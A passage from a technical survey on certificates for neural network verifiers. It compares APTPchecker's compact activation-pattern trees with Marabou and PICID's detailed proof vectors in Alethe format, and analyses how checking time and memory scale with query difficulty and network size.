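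A leaf that fixes the phase of every neuron is an ordinary linear problem. Most leaves fix only a few. At the leaf "4 inactive" in the example, the other three neurons can still be in either phase, so this one leaf stands for eight linear problems. The checker gives each undecided neuron an extra variable, a, that must be 0 or 1, which turns the leaf into a mixed-integer problem. For a neuron with output f and an input b between −3 and 5, the constraints are

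f ≥ b,  f ≥ 0,  f ≤ 5a,  f ≤ b + 3(1 − a).

If a = 0, the third constraint forces f to be 0, so b is at most 0 and the neuron is inactive. If a = 1, the first and last constraints together give f = b, so the neuron is active.

A mixed-integer solver typically begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. If this relaxed problem has no solution, the solver finishes the leaf after one linear problem. Otherwise, it splits on a, much as the verifier splits on a neuron. The certificate doesn't record these inner splits, and in the worst case their number doubles with every undecided neuron.

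The size of an APTP file is therefore a poor guide to its checking time. In the experiments, the checker failed to finish some certificates with quite small trees because individual leaves were too hard. Marabou's certificates avoid this problem because checking them takes little more than computing the linear combinations that Isac and colleagues describe, however long the verifier took to find the vectors.

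### Fewer problems and easier ones

APTPchecker has three optimisations to keep the cost of solving down.

*Stabilization* reduces the number of undecided neurons. Before checking the leaves, the checker computes bounds on each neuron's input over the whole range of allowed network inputs. It starts with quick approximations. If these don't determine a neuron's phase, it uses the solver to look for a tighter upper or lower bound. For example, if a neuron's input always lies between 1 and 5, the neuron is always active. The single equation f = b then replaces the four constraints, and the variable a disappears from every leaf. The checker does this once for the whole tree. Duong and colleagues suggest repeating it for parts of the tree, where the splits already made might fix the phases of more neurons.

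*Pruning* reduces the number of leaves to solve. After the checker proves that a leaf is UNSAT, it tries the leaf's parent, which has one fewer fixed phase. If the parent is also UNSAT, so is everything below it, so the checker can skip the parent's other branch and move up another level.

In a correct certificate for an UNSAT query, every parent up to the root is UNSAT, so a solver with unlimited time would always succeed at this test. But the problems get harder closer to the root, which is the original query, so the checker needs a rule for when to stop moving up. The paper mentions such a rule but does not specify it. How much pruning saves also depends on the shape of the tree. In a balanced part with 32 leaves, one leaf and its five ancestors can replace all 32 leaves, leaving the solver six problems instead of 32. In the four-leaf example, pruning saves nothing, because each step up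 from one of the deepest leaves avoids one other leaf but adds one parent to solve.

*Parallel checking* works because each leaf is a separate problem, so different processor cores can check different parts of the tree. Neighbouring leaves differ in a single phase, so a solver that could reuse its work from one leaf on the next would save time. Duong and colleagues note that Gurobi does not support this.

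The first two optimisations, pruning and stabilization, together increased the number of problems the checker completed by 46%. Pruning alone added 5% and stabilization alone 36%. The combined gain is more than the sum of the two, possibly because parents with fewer undecided neurons are easier to solve. The full version completed 363 problems, so the version without either must have completed about 250.

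Without the two optimisations, most certificates had fewer than 2,000 leaves, but 17 had more, and the largest had over 10,000. With them, the checker had to solve fewer than 1,000 problems for each certificate, and the most common number of undecided neurons in a problem fell from around 400 to around 100.

### The experiment on 400 problems

Duong and colleagues tested the checker on 16 image classifiers. Eight are fully connected, with 64 to 3,072 neurons. The other eight, with 320 to 3,920 neurons, are convolutional, meaning that a neuron receives only a small patch of the image or of the previous layer. The largest networks have more than ten times as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network. All the properties concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an image must not change its classification. For each network, the researchers drew properties at random until they had 25 with the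 answer UNSAT. This presumably left out properties too hard for any verifier to settle.

A problem counted as solved only if the verifier finished, wrote the certificate and the checker accepted it, all within 1,000 seconds:

| | NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | Marabou with its own checker |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks (200 problems) | 186 | 69 |
| Convolutional networks (200 problems) | 177 | 1 |
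| All 400 | 363 | 70 |

The researchers also added APTP output to αβ-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2024. They ran two configurations each of αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Each configuration proved between 337 and 400 of the properties, and APTPchecker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of its certificates within the time limit. A user who accepts only checked certificates would therefore lose 0.6% to 6.3% of the UNSAT answers.

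This is much better coverage than any detailed certificate had achieved on networks of this size. The results do not give a checking ratio, because the charts show the total time for solving, recording and checking, and the paper has no separate averages for each. The checker cannot handle residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, although Duong and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to adding them.

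### Few hard leaves or many easy ones

The certificates from the two verifiers look quite different. For the best configuration of each, Duong and colleagues counted the leaves per certificate and the neurons whose phase was still undecided in the problems that the solver received:

| | NeuralSAT | αβ-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves, median | 36 | 180 |
| Leaves, mean | 95 | 230 |
| Undecided neurons, median | 545 | 179 |
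| Undecided neurons, mean | 601 | 414 |

At the median, an αβ-CROWN certificate has five times as many leaves as a NeuralSAT certificate, and each leaf has a third as many undecided neurons. NeuralSAT's trees would take less disk space, but with so few leaves the files are tiny anyway. If the average NeuralSAT leaf is 10 splits deep, 95 leaves take about 12 kilobytes, whereas 95 dense proof vectors for the largest fully connected network would take 4.7 megabytes.

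A larger tree can be faster to check. The test machine has 64 cores. If each core takes one leaf at a time, a certificate with 36 leaves uses at most 36 of them, and the check takes at least as long as the hardest leaf. A certificate with 180 easier leaves spreads the work more evenly. Extra splits can also make a leaf easier to solve, since each one fixes a phase that the solver would otherwise have to consider both ways. But each split also adds a leaf, so beyond some point the additional leaves take more time to solve than the splits save.

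Duong and colleagues suggest that NeuralSAT could make this trade deliberately by producing larger trees with easier leaves. They also suggest that engineers use the fastest settings while a network is still changing, then switch to settings that make proofs easier to check once all properties hold. They have not tested either idea, and the table is only indirect evidence for either, because the two verifiers differ in more than how often they split.

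### How much of the gap is due to the checker?

The result of 363 to 70 compares two verifiers as well as two checkers. If Marabou has not finished after 1,000 seconds, its checker never runs, and Marabou is a much slower verifier on problems like these. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *NeuralSAT*, cite the 2024 competition, where NeuralSAT scored 1,113 points and Marabou 751. NeuralSAT computes most of its bounds on a graphics processor, and the test machine had a powerful one. Marabou also has to switch off some of its fast components to produce certificates, as an earlier section described.

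The slides for the conference talk contain a fairer test. For the talk, Duong and colleagues made Marabou write APTP certificates too, and then compared the checkers on 54 problems that Marabou had verified. The slides give the following times in seconds, here with two column headings swapped:

| | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's checker | 4 | 204 | 785 |
| APTPchecker | 3 | 9 | 38 |

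The slides give a median of 204 seconds and a mean of 4 seconds, which is impossible. If half of the checks took at least 204 seconds, the mean would be at least 102 seconds.

The two checkers are about equally fast on a typical problem, but APTPchecker was more than 20 times as fast on the hard ones. Checking all 54 certificates took about three hours with Marabou's checker and eight minutes with APTPchecker. APTPchecker can be faster even though it solves leaves again instead of checking a ready-made vector for each, because Marabou's checker also has to go through every lemma in the certificate, and there are often many times more lemmas than leaves. APTPchecker doesn't check how the verifier reached its conclusion and may not even have to visit every leaf.

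The factor of 20 is hard to interpret because APTPchecker can use all 64 cores and the slides give only elapsed time. If Marabou's checker ran on one core, as seems likely, parallel computing alone could explain the difference, and APTPchecker may even have used more total processor time.

The other is that the paper does not make clear which Marabou checker it used. It cites the 2023 paper on the Imandra checker as the source for its baseline, and that checker is much slower than the C++ one because it works in exact arithmetic. If Duong and colleagues did use the Imandra checker, the C++ checker might well have beaten APTPchecker on the same problems, and the comparison would mostly show how much exact arithmetic slows checking. If they used the C++ checker, the result is much stronger. There is no independent comparison, since technical issues kept Isac and colleagues from generating and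 checking NeuralSAT's certificates when they evaluated PICID.

The choice of checker seems to matter less to the main result than the choice of verifier. If the 54 problems are all that Marabou could verify in that test, it would have finished more than 300 problems behind NeuralSAT even with a checker that took no time.

### Production overhead

Duong and colleagues write that verifiers can produce APTP certificates with "minimal overhead", but give no percentage. Their charts have one curve for the verifier alone and another for solving, recording and checking together, so they don't show the overhead of recording separately.

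The claim is still plausible. A branch-and-bound verifier already has the list of phases for the pattern it is working on, so it can record a leaf by copying that list. Marabou has to update a vector every time it tightens a bound, yet its measured overhead was only 5.7%.

The compact format probably has a greater advantage in the cost that this 5.7% leaves out. An APTP certificate doesn't record how the verifier closed a leaf, so the verifier can compute its bounds by any method, including symbolic methods on a graphics processor, as long as it splits only on neurons. For networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT normally splits the input ranges instead, which a list of neuron phases cannot describe.

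### Trust in Gurobi

APTPchecker has about 600 lines of Python for the basic algorithm and 200 for the optimisations, far fewer than the verifiers it checks. Duong and colleagues prove on paper that the algorithm accepts a certificate only if the query is UNSAT, but the proof assumes that the solver is always right.

That is a large assumption, because Gurobi is a far bigger program than the checker and calculates with floating-point numbers, so it can make rounding errors just as a verifier can. If Gurobi wrongly finds a solution at a leaf, the checker rejects a good certificate, which is harmless. But the checker can accept a false claim of safety if Gurobi wrongly reports that there is no solution. Errors in stabilization can also lead it to accept a false claim, since a bound that is too tight may exclude an input that breaks the property.

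The check is also not fully independent of the verifier, because NeuralSAT uses Gurobi too and has its own version of stabilization. For small fully connected networks, the latest version of NeuralSAT first tries to solve the whole query as a mixed-integer problem. If that works, there are no splits to record, so the certificate would be a single leaf and the checker would give Gurobi almost the same problem again. A bug in Gurobi could then cause the same error in both programs.

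Duong and colleagues reply that checkers commonly trust a few external tools; for example, checkers built with a theorem prover assume that the prover is correct. They add that running several solvers could guard against errors in any one of them.

The comparison with theorem provers is not very convincing, because many provers depend only on a small core being correct, and that core does not round. Using several solvers is a better answer. Two solvers from different companies are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same leaf, though both would still round, and checking would take roughly twice as much computation. The published experiments use only Gurobi.

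The tests of the checker's code do not cover this risk either. Duong and colleagues ran CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a Python program, on a simplified version of about 100 lines. This version omits the optimisations and replaces Gurobi's answer with a simple condition on the numbers in each leaf. CrossHair confirmed the expected result on 58 paths before it ran out of time, and returned "unknown" overall. The researchers acknowledge that this is not exhaustive. By comparison, the correctness proof for the Imandra checker covers the actual code and every possible certificate, apart from lemmas.

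Replacing Gurobi with an exact solver at the leaves could close much of the gap. The version of SCIP that works with fractions writes a certificate for each mixed-integer problem it solves. A simple program could check each leaf's certificate, so the user would no longer have to trust the solver. But exact solving is slower, and keeping those certificates would mean storing a detailed reason for every leaf again.

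## PICID: detailed proofs in a standard format

PICID writes down a reason for every step that its conclusion needs, whereas an APTP certificate leaves out the reasons at the leaves, so the user has to trust Gurobi to find them again. PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a text format designed for SMT solvers. An independent program, Carcara, then checks the file in exact arithmetic.

The method goes back to *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), which used proof vectors only to speed up Marabou's search. The 2026 revision named the method PICID and added the certificates. The programme of FMCAD (2026), a conference on formal methods in computer-aided design, lists the PICID talk for 17 September.

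### A SAT solver in charge of the case splits

In PICID, the SAT solver CaDiCaL chooses where to split, which Marabou normally does itself. Each neuron i has a Boolean variable Xᵢ, which is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive. CaDiCaL starts with a trivial formula that only requires each neuron to be either active or inactive. Marabou keeps the equations and bounds.

CaDiCaL repeatedly picks a neuron and a phase. Marabou then adds the matching bounds, tightens others, and reports any neuron whose phase has become fixed. If the linear part has no solution, Marabou returns a *conflict clause*, which forbids a combination of phases. If Marabou finds a solution that respects every ReLU, the query is SAT and the search can stop, even if CaDiCaL has not assigned all its variables. The query is UNSAT once CaDiCaL derives the empty clause.

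SMT solvers have long divided their work this way. The programs communicate through IPASIR-UP, a general interface for connecting SAT solvers to other reasoning programs, so a different SAT solver could replace CaDiCaL. According to Isac and colleagues, no neural network verifier had supported this interface before.

This division of work also changes the certificate from a tree to a list of clauses that ends with the empty clause, much like a SAT proof. Some clauses depend on Marabou's arithmetic and need a proof vector. The others follow from earlier clauses by logic alone, and CaDiCaL can justify those with LRAT hints.

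### Learning clauses from proof vectors

When Marabou finds a contradiction, it could use a clause to forbid the exact combination of phases that CaDiCaL has chosen so far. This naive clause is correct, but it rules out only the part of the search that Marabou has just finished, whereas a clause that mentions fewer phases rules out more.

The proof vector shows which phases matter. Take the three-neuron network from the first section and the query y ≤ −1, and suppose that CaDiCaL has made neurons 2 and 3 inactive. The proof vector gives the familiar sum

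−f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y,

which proves UNSAT with the help of only one bound from outside the query, b₃ ≤ 0. Here that bound comes from the assumption that neuron 3 is inactive, so Marabou can return the clause X₃, "neuron 3 is active", instead of the naive clause "X₂ or X₃".

Three neurons have eight combinations of phases. The naive clause excludes two of them and the shorter clause excludes four. Each phase that a clause leaves out doubles the number of combinations it excludes, although bounds may already have ruled out many of them.

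The algorithm includes only neurons whose phase is fixed and whose bounds or equations the proof uses in the following ways. It adds an inactive neuron to the clause if the sum uses the upper bound of the neuron's input or output. It adds an active neuron if the sum uses the lower bound of the neuron's input or if the vector has a nonzero multiplier for the equation that makes input and output equal.

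A bound may come from a lemma that itself depends on earlier splits. In that case, the algorithm examines the lemma's proof vector and continues until it reaches phases and bounds from the query. Marabou's proof minimization uses the same kind of backward trace to decide which lemmas to keep.

In the example, the lemma on neuron 3 completes the proof. It shows that neuron 3 cannot be active, whether or not the other neurons are active, which gives the clause "not X₃". Together with the clause X₃, this yields the empty clause, so the query is UNSAT.

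### How much the learned clauses help

Clause learning can make the certificate smaller as well as the search faster, because a region that CaDiCaL never enters needs no proof vector. Isac and colleagues measured only the effect on speed in 2025. They compared several kinds of clauses on the robot navigation benchmark, which has 2,126 SAT and 214 UNSAT queries. Every version solved every query, with the following average times:

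| Version of Marabou | SAT queries (s) | UNSAT queries (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No clause learning | 0.054 | 8.29 |
| Naive clauses | 0.094 | 3.18 |
| Clauses from Gurobi | 0.091 | 3.09 |
| Clauses from proof vectors | 0.066 | 2.34 |

On UNSAT queries, the version with proof vectors was 3.5 times as fast as the one without clause learning. Most of this gain came with the naive clauses, which already made Marabou 2.6 times as fast. The better clauses from proof vectors contributed a further factor of about 1.4. All the versions with clauses also used two search techniques from SAT solving: VSIDS, which prefers to split on variables that appear in recent conflict clauses, and restarts, which begin the search again from time to time but keep the learned clauses.

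The Gurobi version used Gurobi to solve the linear problems and to find a minimal set of contradictory constraints, which should give short clauses. It was hardly faster than the naive version. The time spent finding the minimal set may have cancelled the benefit, but this version also changed the linear solver, so the two effects are hard to separate.

On the 180 ACAS Xu queries, each run had one CPU, 64 gigabytes of memory and 30 hours. Marabou without clause learning solved 175 queries, and all the versions with clauses from proof vectors solved 180. The averages below cover the queries that every version solved:

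| Version of Marabou | SAT queries (s) | UNSAT queries (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No clause learning | 1,114 | 8,432 |
| Clauses from proof vectors | 541 | 3,246 |
| The same, with VSIDS and restarts | 465 | 2,806 |
| The same as the second row, with smaller clauses | 540 | 3,540 |

The version in the last row adds an algorithm that tries to remove more phases from each clause. UNSAT queries were 9% slower with it than with the plain version, so the extra reduction was not worth the time here.

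The baseline in both tables is again the slower Marabou, without symbolic bound tightening or parallel search. A third experiment, which used *neural activation patterns*, shows how much this matters. These patterns are conditions on the phases of selected neurons. For example, one might check whether any input matches a pattern typical of the digit 0, does not match a pattern typical of the digit 1, and is still not classified as 0. CaDiCaL can take such conditions directly as clauses. NeuralSAT could handle them only after the researchers added outputs to the network to expose the hidden neurons.

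On the 235 simplest queries, which have one pattern each, clause learning did worse than both NeuralSAT and the full version of Marabou. On 912 queries with two patterns and 1,020 with three, it did much better. NeuralSAT answered many of these quickly through a built-in attack that looks for counterexamples before the search begins, but with the attack switched off, all its runs exceeded the time or memory limit.

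These results provide little evidence about certificates, because every query in the initial tests returned SAT or timed out. The researchers therefore narrowed the input ranges of the three-pattern queries to obtain UNSAT answers. In this scenario, the only one with UNSAT answers, the fastest program was the full version of Marabou, which could not produce a certificate. The researchers suspect that its symbolic bounds work especially well on narrow ranges.

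### What an Alethe file contains

Alethe began as the format of the SMT solver veriT, and cvc5 can now write it too. It extends SMT-LIB, the input language that the APTP notation is modelled on. Each step has a name, a clause, the rule that justifies the clause, and the names of any earlier steps it relies on. Some rules also take arguments, such as multipliers.

Carcara accepts a certificate if the assumptions at the start match the original problem, every step follows its rule, and the last step is the empty clause. It is written in Rust and has a separate procedure for each of about 90 rules. In the first published version, these procedures took up about 6,500 lines of code, and parsing and similar tasks took up another 6,000. Carcara is much longer than APTPchecker, which has 800 lines, but it doesn't rely on a commercial solver for the difficult part.

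Carcara has no correctness proof like the Imandra checker's, but people outside neural network verification also use it, and they may find bugs that matter here too. The theorem provers Isabelle/HOL and Coq can also read Alethe proofs, although they often cannot handle large ones.

Checking a proof in the general format requires extra work that a dedicated checker avoids. Marabou's C++ checker already has the matrix A in memory and can look up any equation by its row number, while Carcara works with formulas. To match an assumption with the original problem, Carcara first looks for an identical formula, which takes almost no time. But Alethe also allows a program to swap the two sides of an equation, so if Carcara finds no identical formula, it compares the assumption with the problem's formulas one by one. On large problems with many similar formulas, this can take up most of the checking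 time. A network's equations are long and similar, so a verifier can avoid this slow search by copying them exactly.

### From a proof vector to an Alethe step

Marabou's own certificate stores multipliers only for the equations and leaves the checker to choose the bounds. An Alethe step must also list the bounds, with a multiplier for each.

The vector (0, 0, −1, −2, 0, 0, 0) from the running example turns into seven multipliers:

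| Equation or bound | Multiplier | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ − b₃ = 0 | −1 | −f₁ + b₃ |
| f₂ + 2f₃ − y = 0 | −2 | −2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y |
| f₁ ≥ 0 | 1 | f₁ |
| −b₃ ≥ 0 | 1 | −b₃ |
| f₂ ≥ 0 | 2 | 2f₂ |
| f₃ ≥ 0 | 4 | 4f₃ |
| −1 − y ≥ 0 | 2 | −2 − 2y |

All the variables cancel, and what remains is −2 ≥ 0, a contradiction. The five equations with multiplier zero do not appear. With short names for the equations and bounds, the step could look like this:

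`(step t7 (cl (not eq3) (not eq4) (not f1_low) (not b3_up) (not f2_low) (not f3_low) (not y_up)) :rule la_generic :args (-1 -2 1 1 2 4 2))`

The clause requires at least one of the seven to be false. Further steps remove the equations and the query's bounds, leaving only the phase of neuron 3.

This step takes about 140 bytes. The dense vector takes 56 bytes, and storing only its two nonzero entries takes 24.

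Example 6 in the paper on PICID shows the same growth. Its proof vector is (1, −1, −1, −1, 1), and the Alethe step has 11 multipliers, five for the equations and six for bounds. Another step of that proof uses only one equation and three bounds, because its vector is mostly zeros.

On a real network, the multipliers are long decimals instead of small whole numbers. In the worst case, a vector for an ACAS Xu network has 605 nonzero entries, and all 910 variables also need a bound. At 20 characters per number, the 1,515 multipliers take about 30 kilobytes, six times as much as the dense binary vector, and the names of the equations and bounds take additional space. Sparse vectors would give far shorter steps. Isac and colleagues report no file sizes, so these calculations are only a guide to how much space the format can take.

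The bound multipliers must also match the equation multipliers exactly. If a bound's multiplier is wrong in its last digit, a tiny multiple of the variable stays in the sum, and a checker that never rounds cannot accept the step. The equation multipliers themselves may be rounded numbers from Marabou's linear solver, as they were for the Imandra checker.

Alethe output moderately increased the time for UNSAT queries, by a factor of 1.18 to 1.6. This increase is well above the 5.7% that the researchers measured for Marabou's first certificates, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the search procedure has also changed.

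A leaner format might reduce the overhead. *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) proposes one, eDRAT, which adds arithmetic and other theories to the SAT format DRAT. In tests with cvc5, recording eDRAT proofs added much less time than recording proofs in the solver's other formats. A separate program fills in the missing details afterwards, and a checker written and proved correct in Lean confirms the result. As with DRAT, some of the work moves from the solver to the checking stage. Nobody seems to have tried eDRAT on neural networks.

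### Lemmas that wait

Marabou can delete unneeded lemmas from memory, but removing a step from the middle of a file means rewriting what follows.

When Marabou derives a lemma, its proof therefore stays in memory, and PICID writes the proof to the file only after a contradiction has been shown to depend on the lemma. The backward trace that finds the phases for a conflict clause also finds these lemmas.

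Even with waiting, the file may include proofs of conflict clauses that turn out to be unnecessary for deriving the final empty clause. A trimming tool that works backward from the end could remove these steps, much as DRAT-trim does.

### Sixteen cores for solving and one for checking

Unlike Marabou's ordinary proof mode, PICID can search in parallel. Several workers write their steps to a shared file, which becomes a single certificate. They can write in almost any order, but Alethe requires each step to come after the ones it uses.

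Parallel search makes the checking ratio harder to interpret because Carcara still uses only one thread. Suppose that 16 cores take 100 seconds to solve a query and the check takes 400 seconds. The checking ratio is 4 in elapsed time, which matters to a user waiting for the result. Solving used 1,600 seconds of processor time, so the ratio is only 0.25 for a user who pays for computing time.

In principle, several threads could check an Alethe proof in parallel, because a program can check each step separately, as it can in an LRAT proof.

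Memory may be the tighter limit, because Carcara reads the whole certificate before it starts checking and keeps it in memory, storing repeated formulas only once.

### Holes

Like recent versions of Marabou, PICID tests each proof vector before storing it. If the vector fails the test, PICID writes the clause as a *hole*, a step without a justification.

Carcara's manual calls a certificate "holey", rather than erroneous, if the program found no error but could not check everything. This can happen because the certificate contains a hole, or because a step uses a rule that Carcara does not support and the user has told the program to let such steps pass. Alethe's release notes are stricter and state that a proof with a hole is not valid.

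A holey certificate still proves that the query is UNSAT if the clauses at the holes are true. Those clauses are in the file, so anyone can pass them to another solver, as the researchers did with Marabou's faulty leaves in 2022. If that solver also writes Alethe, as cvc5 does, its proof could replace the hole. An APTP certificate effectively has a hole at every leaf, which Gurobi fills during the check.

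Holes were rare, and over 99% of PICID's certificates passed the check. In the 2022 experiment, which used a floating-point checker, only 86% of the certificates were free of faulty leaves. The benchmarks differ, so comparing these figures doesn't cleanly measure the improvement. But PICID's result removes the worry that rounded multipliers would fail in large numbers under an exact checker.

### One wrong answer

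PICID gave one unsound answer in the evaluation, reporting UNSAT for a satisfiable query from cersyve, the benchmark on control systems. This kind of mistake is dangerous because the user would believe that an unsafe controller is safe.

The certificate pointed to the problem. A false statement has no correct proof, so if the verifier makes a mistake in the part of its work that the certificate covers, some step must fail the check or remain a hole. Without a certificate, this answer would have looked like any other UNSAT answer, and someone would have needed a second verifier or a lucky test input to notice the mistake.

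This case is a stronger argument for certificates than the many certificates that passed, because the answer itself was wrong. When Marabou's earlier certificates had faults, its answers were still right.

### What the certificates still leave out

Preprocessing remains the main gap, as it was in Marabou's first certificates. Alethe could in principle express many of the simplifications made at this stage, since tightening a bound or merging two equal variables is ordinary linear reasoning. But Marabou would have to be changed to record them, and the extra steps would make the proof file larger.

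PICID also still lacks the symbolic methods used by faster verifiers such as NeuralSAT. NeuralSAT ran without its certificates in the 2026 evaluation, so the experiment compares PICID, which justifies its answers in detail, with a verifier whose answers the user had to take on trust.

A fairer comparison is with an SMT solver that writes Alethe proofs itself. This approach would need no specialised verifier, and the certificate could cover the whole query, including any preprocessing that the solver records. But cvc5 was far too slow for the ACAS Xu queries in the preliminary experiments. For now, a user who wants an Alethe certificate for networks of this size needs a specialised verifier to find the proof.

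## Does certificate cost grow faster than solving cost?

For a fixed network, the cost of a detailed certificate should grow no faster than the cost of solving as queries get harder, provided the checker uses floating-point numbers. A larger network can raise the cost of checking relative to solving, and a compact certificate can take far longer to check than its size suggests. The published measurements are consistent with this, but they leave out the hardest queries, where faster growth would show up.

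### At most one vector per step

The verifier adds at most one proof vector to the certificate for each leaf and each lemma, and writing each vector takes time. On a given network, certificate size can therefore grow at most in proportion to solving time.

The same reasoning applies to the overhead of producing certificates. Marabou updates a vector only when it tightens a bound, and it uses the same tableau row for both steps. Isac and colleagues describe the overhead in their 2022 experiment as relatively small on all queries, so even the hard queries do not seem to have had an overhead much larger than the 5.7% average.

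For each proof vector, the checker computes one weighted sum. With numbers of fixed length, this takes time proportional to the number of nonzero entries in A, which depends on the network, not on the length of the search. Checking time is therefore at most a fixed multiple of solving time, however hard the query. Translating the certificate into Alethe doesn't change this bound, because each proof vector becomes a step with at most one additional multiplier per variable, as Isac and colleagues prove.

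The multiple depends on the network. To record a lemma, Marabou may only have to copy a vector it already stores, with one number per row of A. The checker has to go through all the nonzero entries of A. In the worst case, checking a step therefore takes about k times as much work as recording it, where k is the average number of nonzero entries per row. This average is about 23 in an ACAS Xu network and about 165 in the Cora network, where each neuron receives far more inputs.

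### Longer fractions

Exact arithmetic could undermine the argument if numbers got longer as the search went on. They have little room to grow in Marabou's certificates, because each leaf's total starts afresh from stored decimals. The timings of five ACAS Xu certificates in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* are consistent with this. The exact checker with lists took 120 times as long as the C++ checker on the certificate that was quickest to check, 146 times as long on the slowest, and at most 179 times as long on the others. The slowdown shows no upward trend, though the C++ checking times covered only a sixfold range, from 2.6 to 15.1 seconds.

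If the solver itself works in fractions, the multipliers it finds are quotients of determinants, which can get longer as the number of rows grows. For 605 rows of 17-digit whole numbers, the standard upper limit on a determinant's length is about 11,000 digits. In practice, multipliers are usually much shorter because most entries of A are zero. Their length depends on the network, not on the number of case splits, so even multipliers at this limit would make each vector larger and slower to check without making the vectors grow during the search.

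The size of the penalty for exactness is still unclear. In a 2024 version of their paper, Desmartin and colleagues report that the Imandra checker took about 106 seconds on average for 90 robot navigation queries. Marabou had solved them in about 0.92 seconds, apparently also an average, so checking took about 115 times as long as solving. In the 2025 version, the ratio for robot navigation was 4.75. The queries and the checker's code both changed between the versions, and the later certificates had no lemmas. Because the ratio varies this much on a single benchmark, the two similar ratios in the 2025 version are weak evidence that exact checking time is always proportional to solving time.

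### Leaves that must be solved again

The argument fails for compact certificates because the checker's work at a leaf has no fixed limit. In the worst case, that work doubles with each additional undecided neuron.

APTPchecker confirmed at least 93.7% of the certificates from every configuration within the time limit, so most leaves in the APTP experiments were evidently far from the worst case. But without separate checking times, we can't tell whether checking became slower relative to solving on the harder problems.

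### Memory

A certificate's size can grow faster than the memory the search needs. A depth-first solver discards each branch after finishing it, but the certificate has to keep them all.

In a full search tree, each additional level of splits adds a fixed amount to the solver's memory but doubles the size of the certificate. For an ACAS Xu network, one set of working vectors takes about 9 megabytes, so saving a copy at every level of a tree 15 splits deep takes about 135 megabytes. The certificate's 32,768 leaf vectors take 159 megabytes. At 25 splits, the working copies take 225 megabytes and the leaf vectors take 162 gigabytes. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* also warns that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks.

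The failures in the minimization experiments fit this pattern. Before minimization, the average ACAS Xu certificate holds up to 1.46 gigabytes of vectors, and Marabou produces it at roughly 4 to 5.5 megabytes per second. At that rate, 16 gigabytes of memory fill up in about an hour, well before the five-hour time limit, and all 57 unsolved queries ran out of memory. For Cora, the rate is about 1.1 megabytes per second, so 16 gigabytes would last about four hours. In those experiments, 81 queries ran out of time and none ran out of memory.

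Writing finished branches to disk would keep the verifier's memory use low, although the file would still grow. The checker could also use little memory if it read the tree in depth-first order, because it needs only the bounds and lemmas along the current branch, but Carcara does not work this way.

### Checking ratios on six benchmarks

The minimization experiments are the best source for ratios of checking time to solving time, because they cover six benchmarks with the same verifier and checker. The first and last columns of figures below show average checking time divided by average solving time.

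| Benchmark | No minimization | No minimization, if SAT queries took no time | Greedy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| cersyve | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Cora | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.17 |
| MaxLeaky | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Robot navigation | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| SafeNLP | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Isac and colleagues include SAT queries, which are often quick, only in their solving averages. The middle column therefore assumes that SAT queries took no time and that UNSAT queries account for all the solving time. The true ratio lies between the two columns as long as SAT queries were not slower than UNSAT queries on average. Cora needs no correction because its averages cover only UNSAT queries.

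The correction matters most for robot navigation, where 2,126 of the 2,340 queries are SAT. In the clause-learning experiments, UNSAT queries took about 94% of the baseline's total time on this benchmark. If their share was similar here, the average UNSAT query took about 5.7 seconds and the checking ratio was about 0.06, about a tenth of the 0.58 in the table.

With greedy minimization, every ratio is below 0.2 even without this correction. Before minimization, only Cora has a ratio above 1. Its queries took by far the longest to solve, but it also has by far the largest network, and network size explains the high ratio better than query difficulty does.

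### Time per vector

Dividing checking time by the number of vectors separates the two effects. One vector takes 0.22 milliseconds to check for ACAS Xu and 33 for Cora. The layer sizes imply about 13,000 weights for an ACAS Xu network and 573,500 for the Cora network, or 44 times as many. Two other benchmarks have networks whose weights can be counted in the same way:

| Benchmark | Weights | Time per vector (ms) | Time per vector and weight (ns) | Nonzero entries per row of A |
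|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 448 | 0.013 | 28 | 9 |
| SafeNLP | 4,096 | 0.11 | 26 | 18 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 0.22 | 17 | 23 |
| Cora | 573,500 | 33 | 58 | 165 |

The number of weights varies by a factor of 1,280, while the time per weight varies by a factor of only 3.4. This is close to what the theory predicts, since nearly all the nonzero entries of A are weights. Cora's time per weight may be higher because the processor's fast memory can easily hold the ACAS Xu matrix but perhaps not Cora's much larger one.

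The checking ratio is the number of vectors recorded per second of solving, multiplied by the seconds needed to check each one. On ACAS Xu, Marabou recorded between 770 and 1,140 vectors per second, depending on how much time went to SAT queries. On Cora, it recorded about 39. The larger Cora network slowed recording by a factor of 20 to 30 but slowed the check of each vector by a factor of about 150, so the ratio rose above 1.

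The size of the increase also fits the estimate based on nonzero entries per row. From robot navigation to Cora, entries per row grow 19-fold and the checking ratio grows about 22-fold, from 0.06 to 1.28. The close agreement may be partly luck, because the estimate is only an upper limit on how fast the ratio can grow and there are only four benchmarks. If the agreement holds more widely, the checking ratio will rise with layer width but not with depth alone.

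### Why the averages cannot settle the question

None of this measures how solving time, certificate size and checking time grow as queries on a single network get harder. That would require measuring all three for many individual queries, including difficult ones.

The 2022 paper plots solving, recording and checking times for each query, in absolute terms and relative to one another. The minimization paper plots individual certificate sizes and running times to compare the algorithms with each other. Neither paper gives the underlying numbers in its text or fits a trend to them. The implementation and scripts for the minimization experiments are public, so other researchers could rerun them and plot checking time against solving time.

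Even a complete plot would omit the queries that failed. If certificates grew faster than solving time on some queries, those queries would run out of memory first, so the remaining ones can make growth look slower than it is.

A benchmark with adjustable difficulty would help. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) constructs robustness queries that are mathematically proven to be UNSAT, independent of any verifier's output. Two of the constructions suit this question particularly well.

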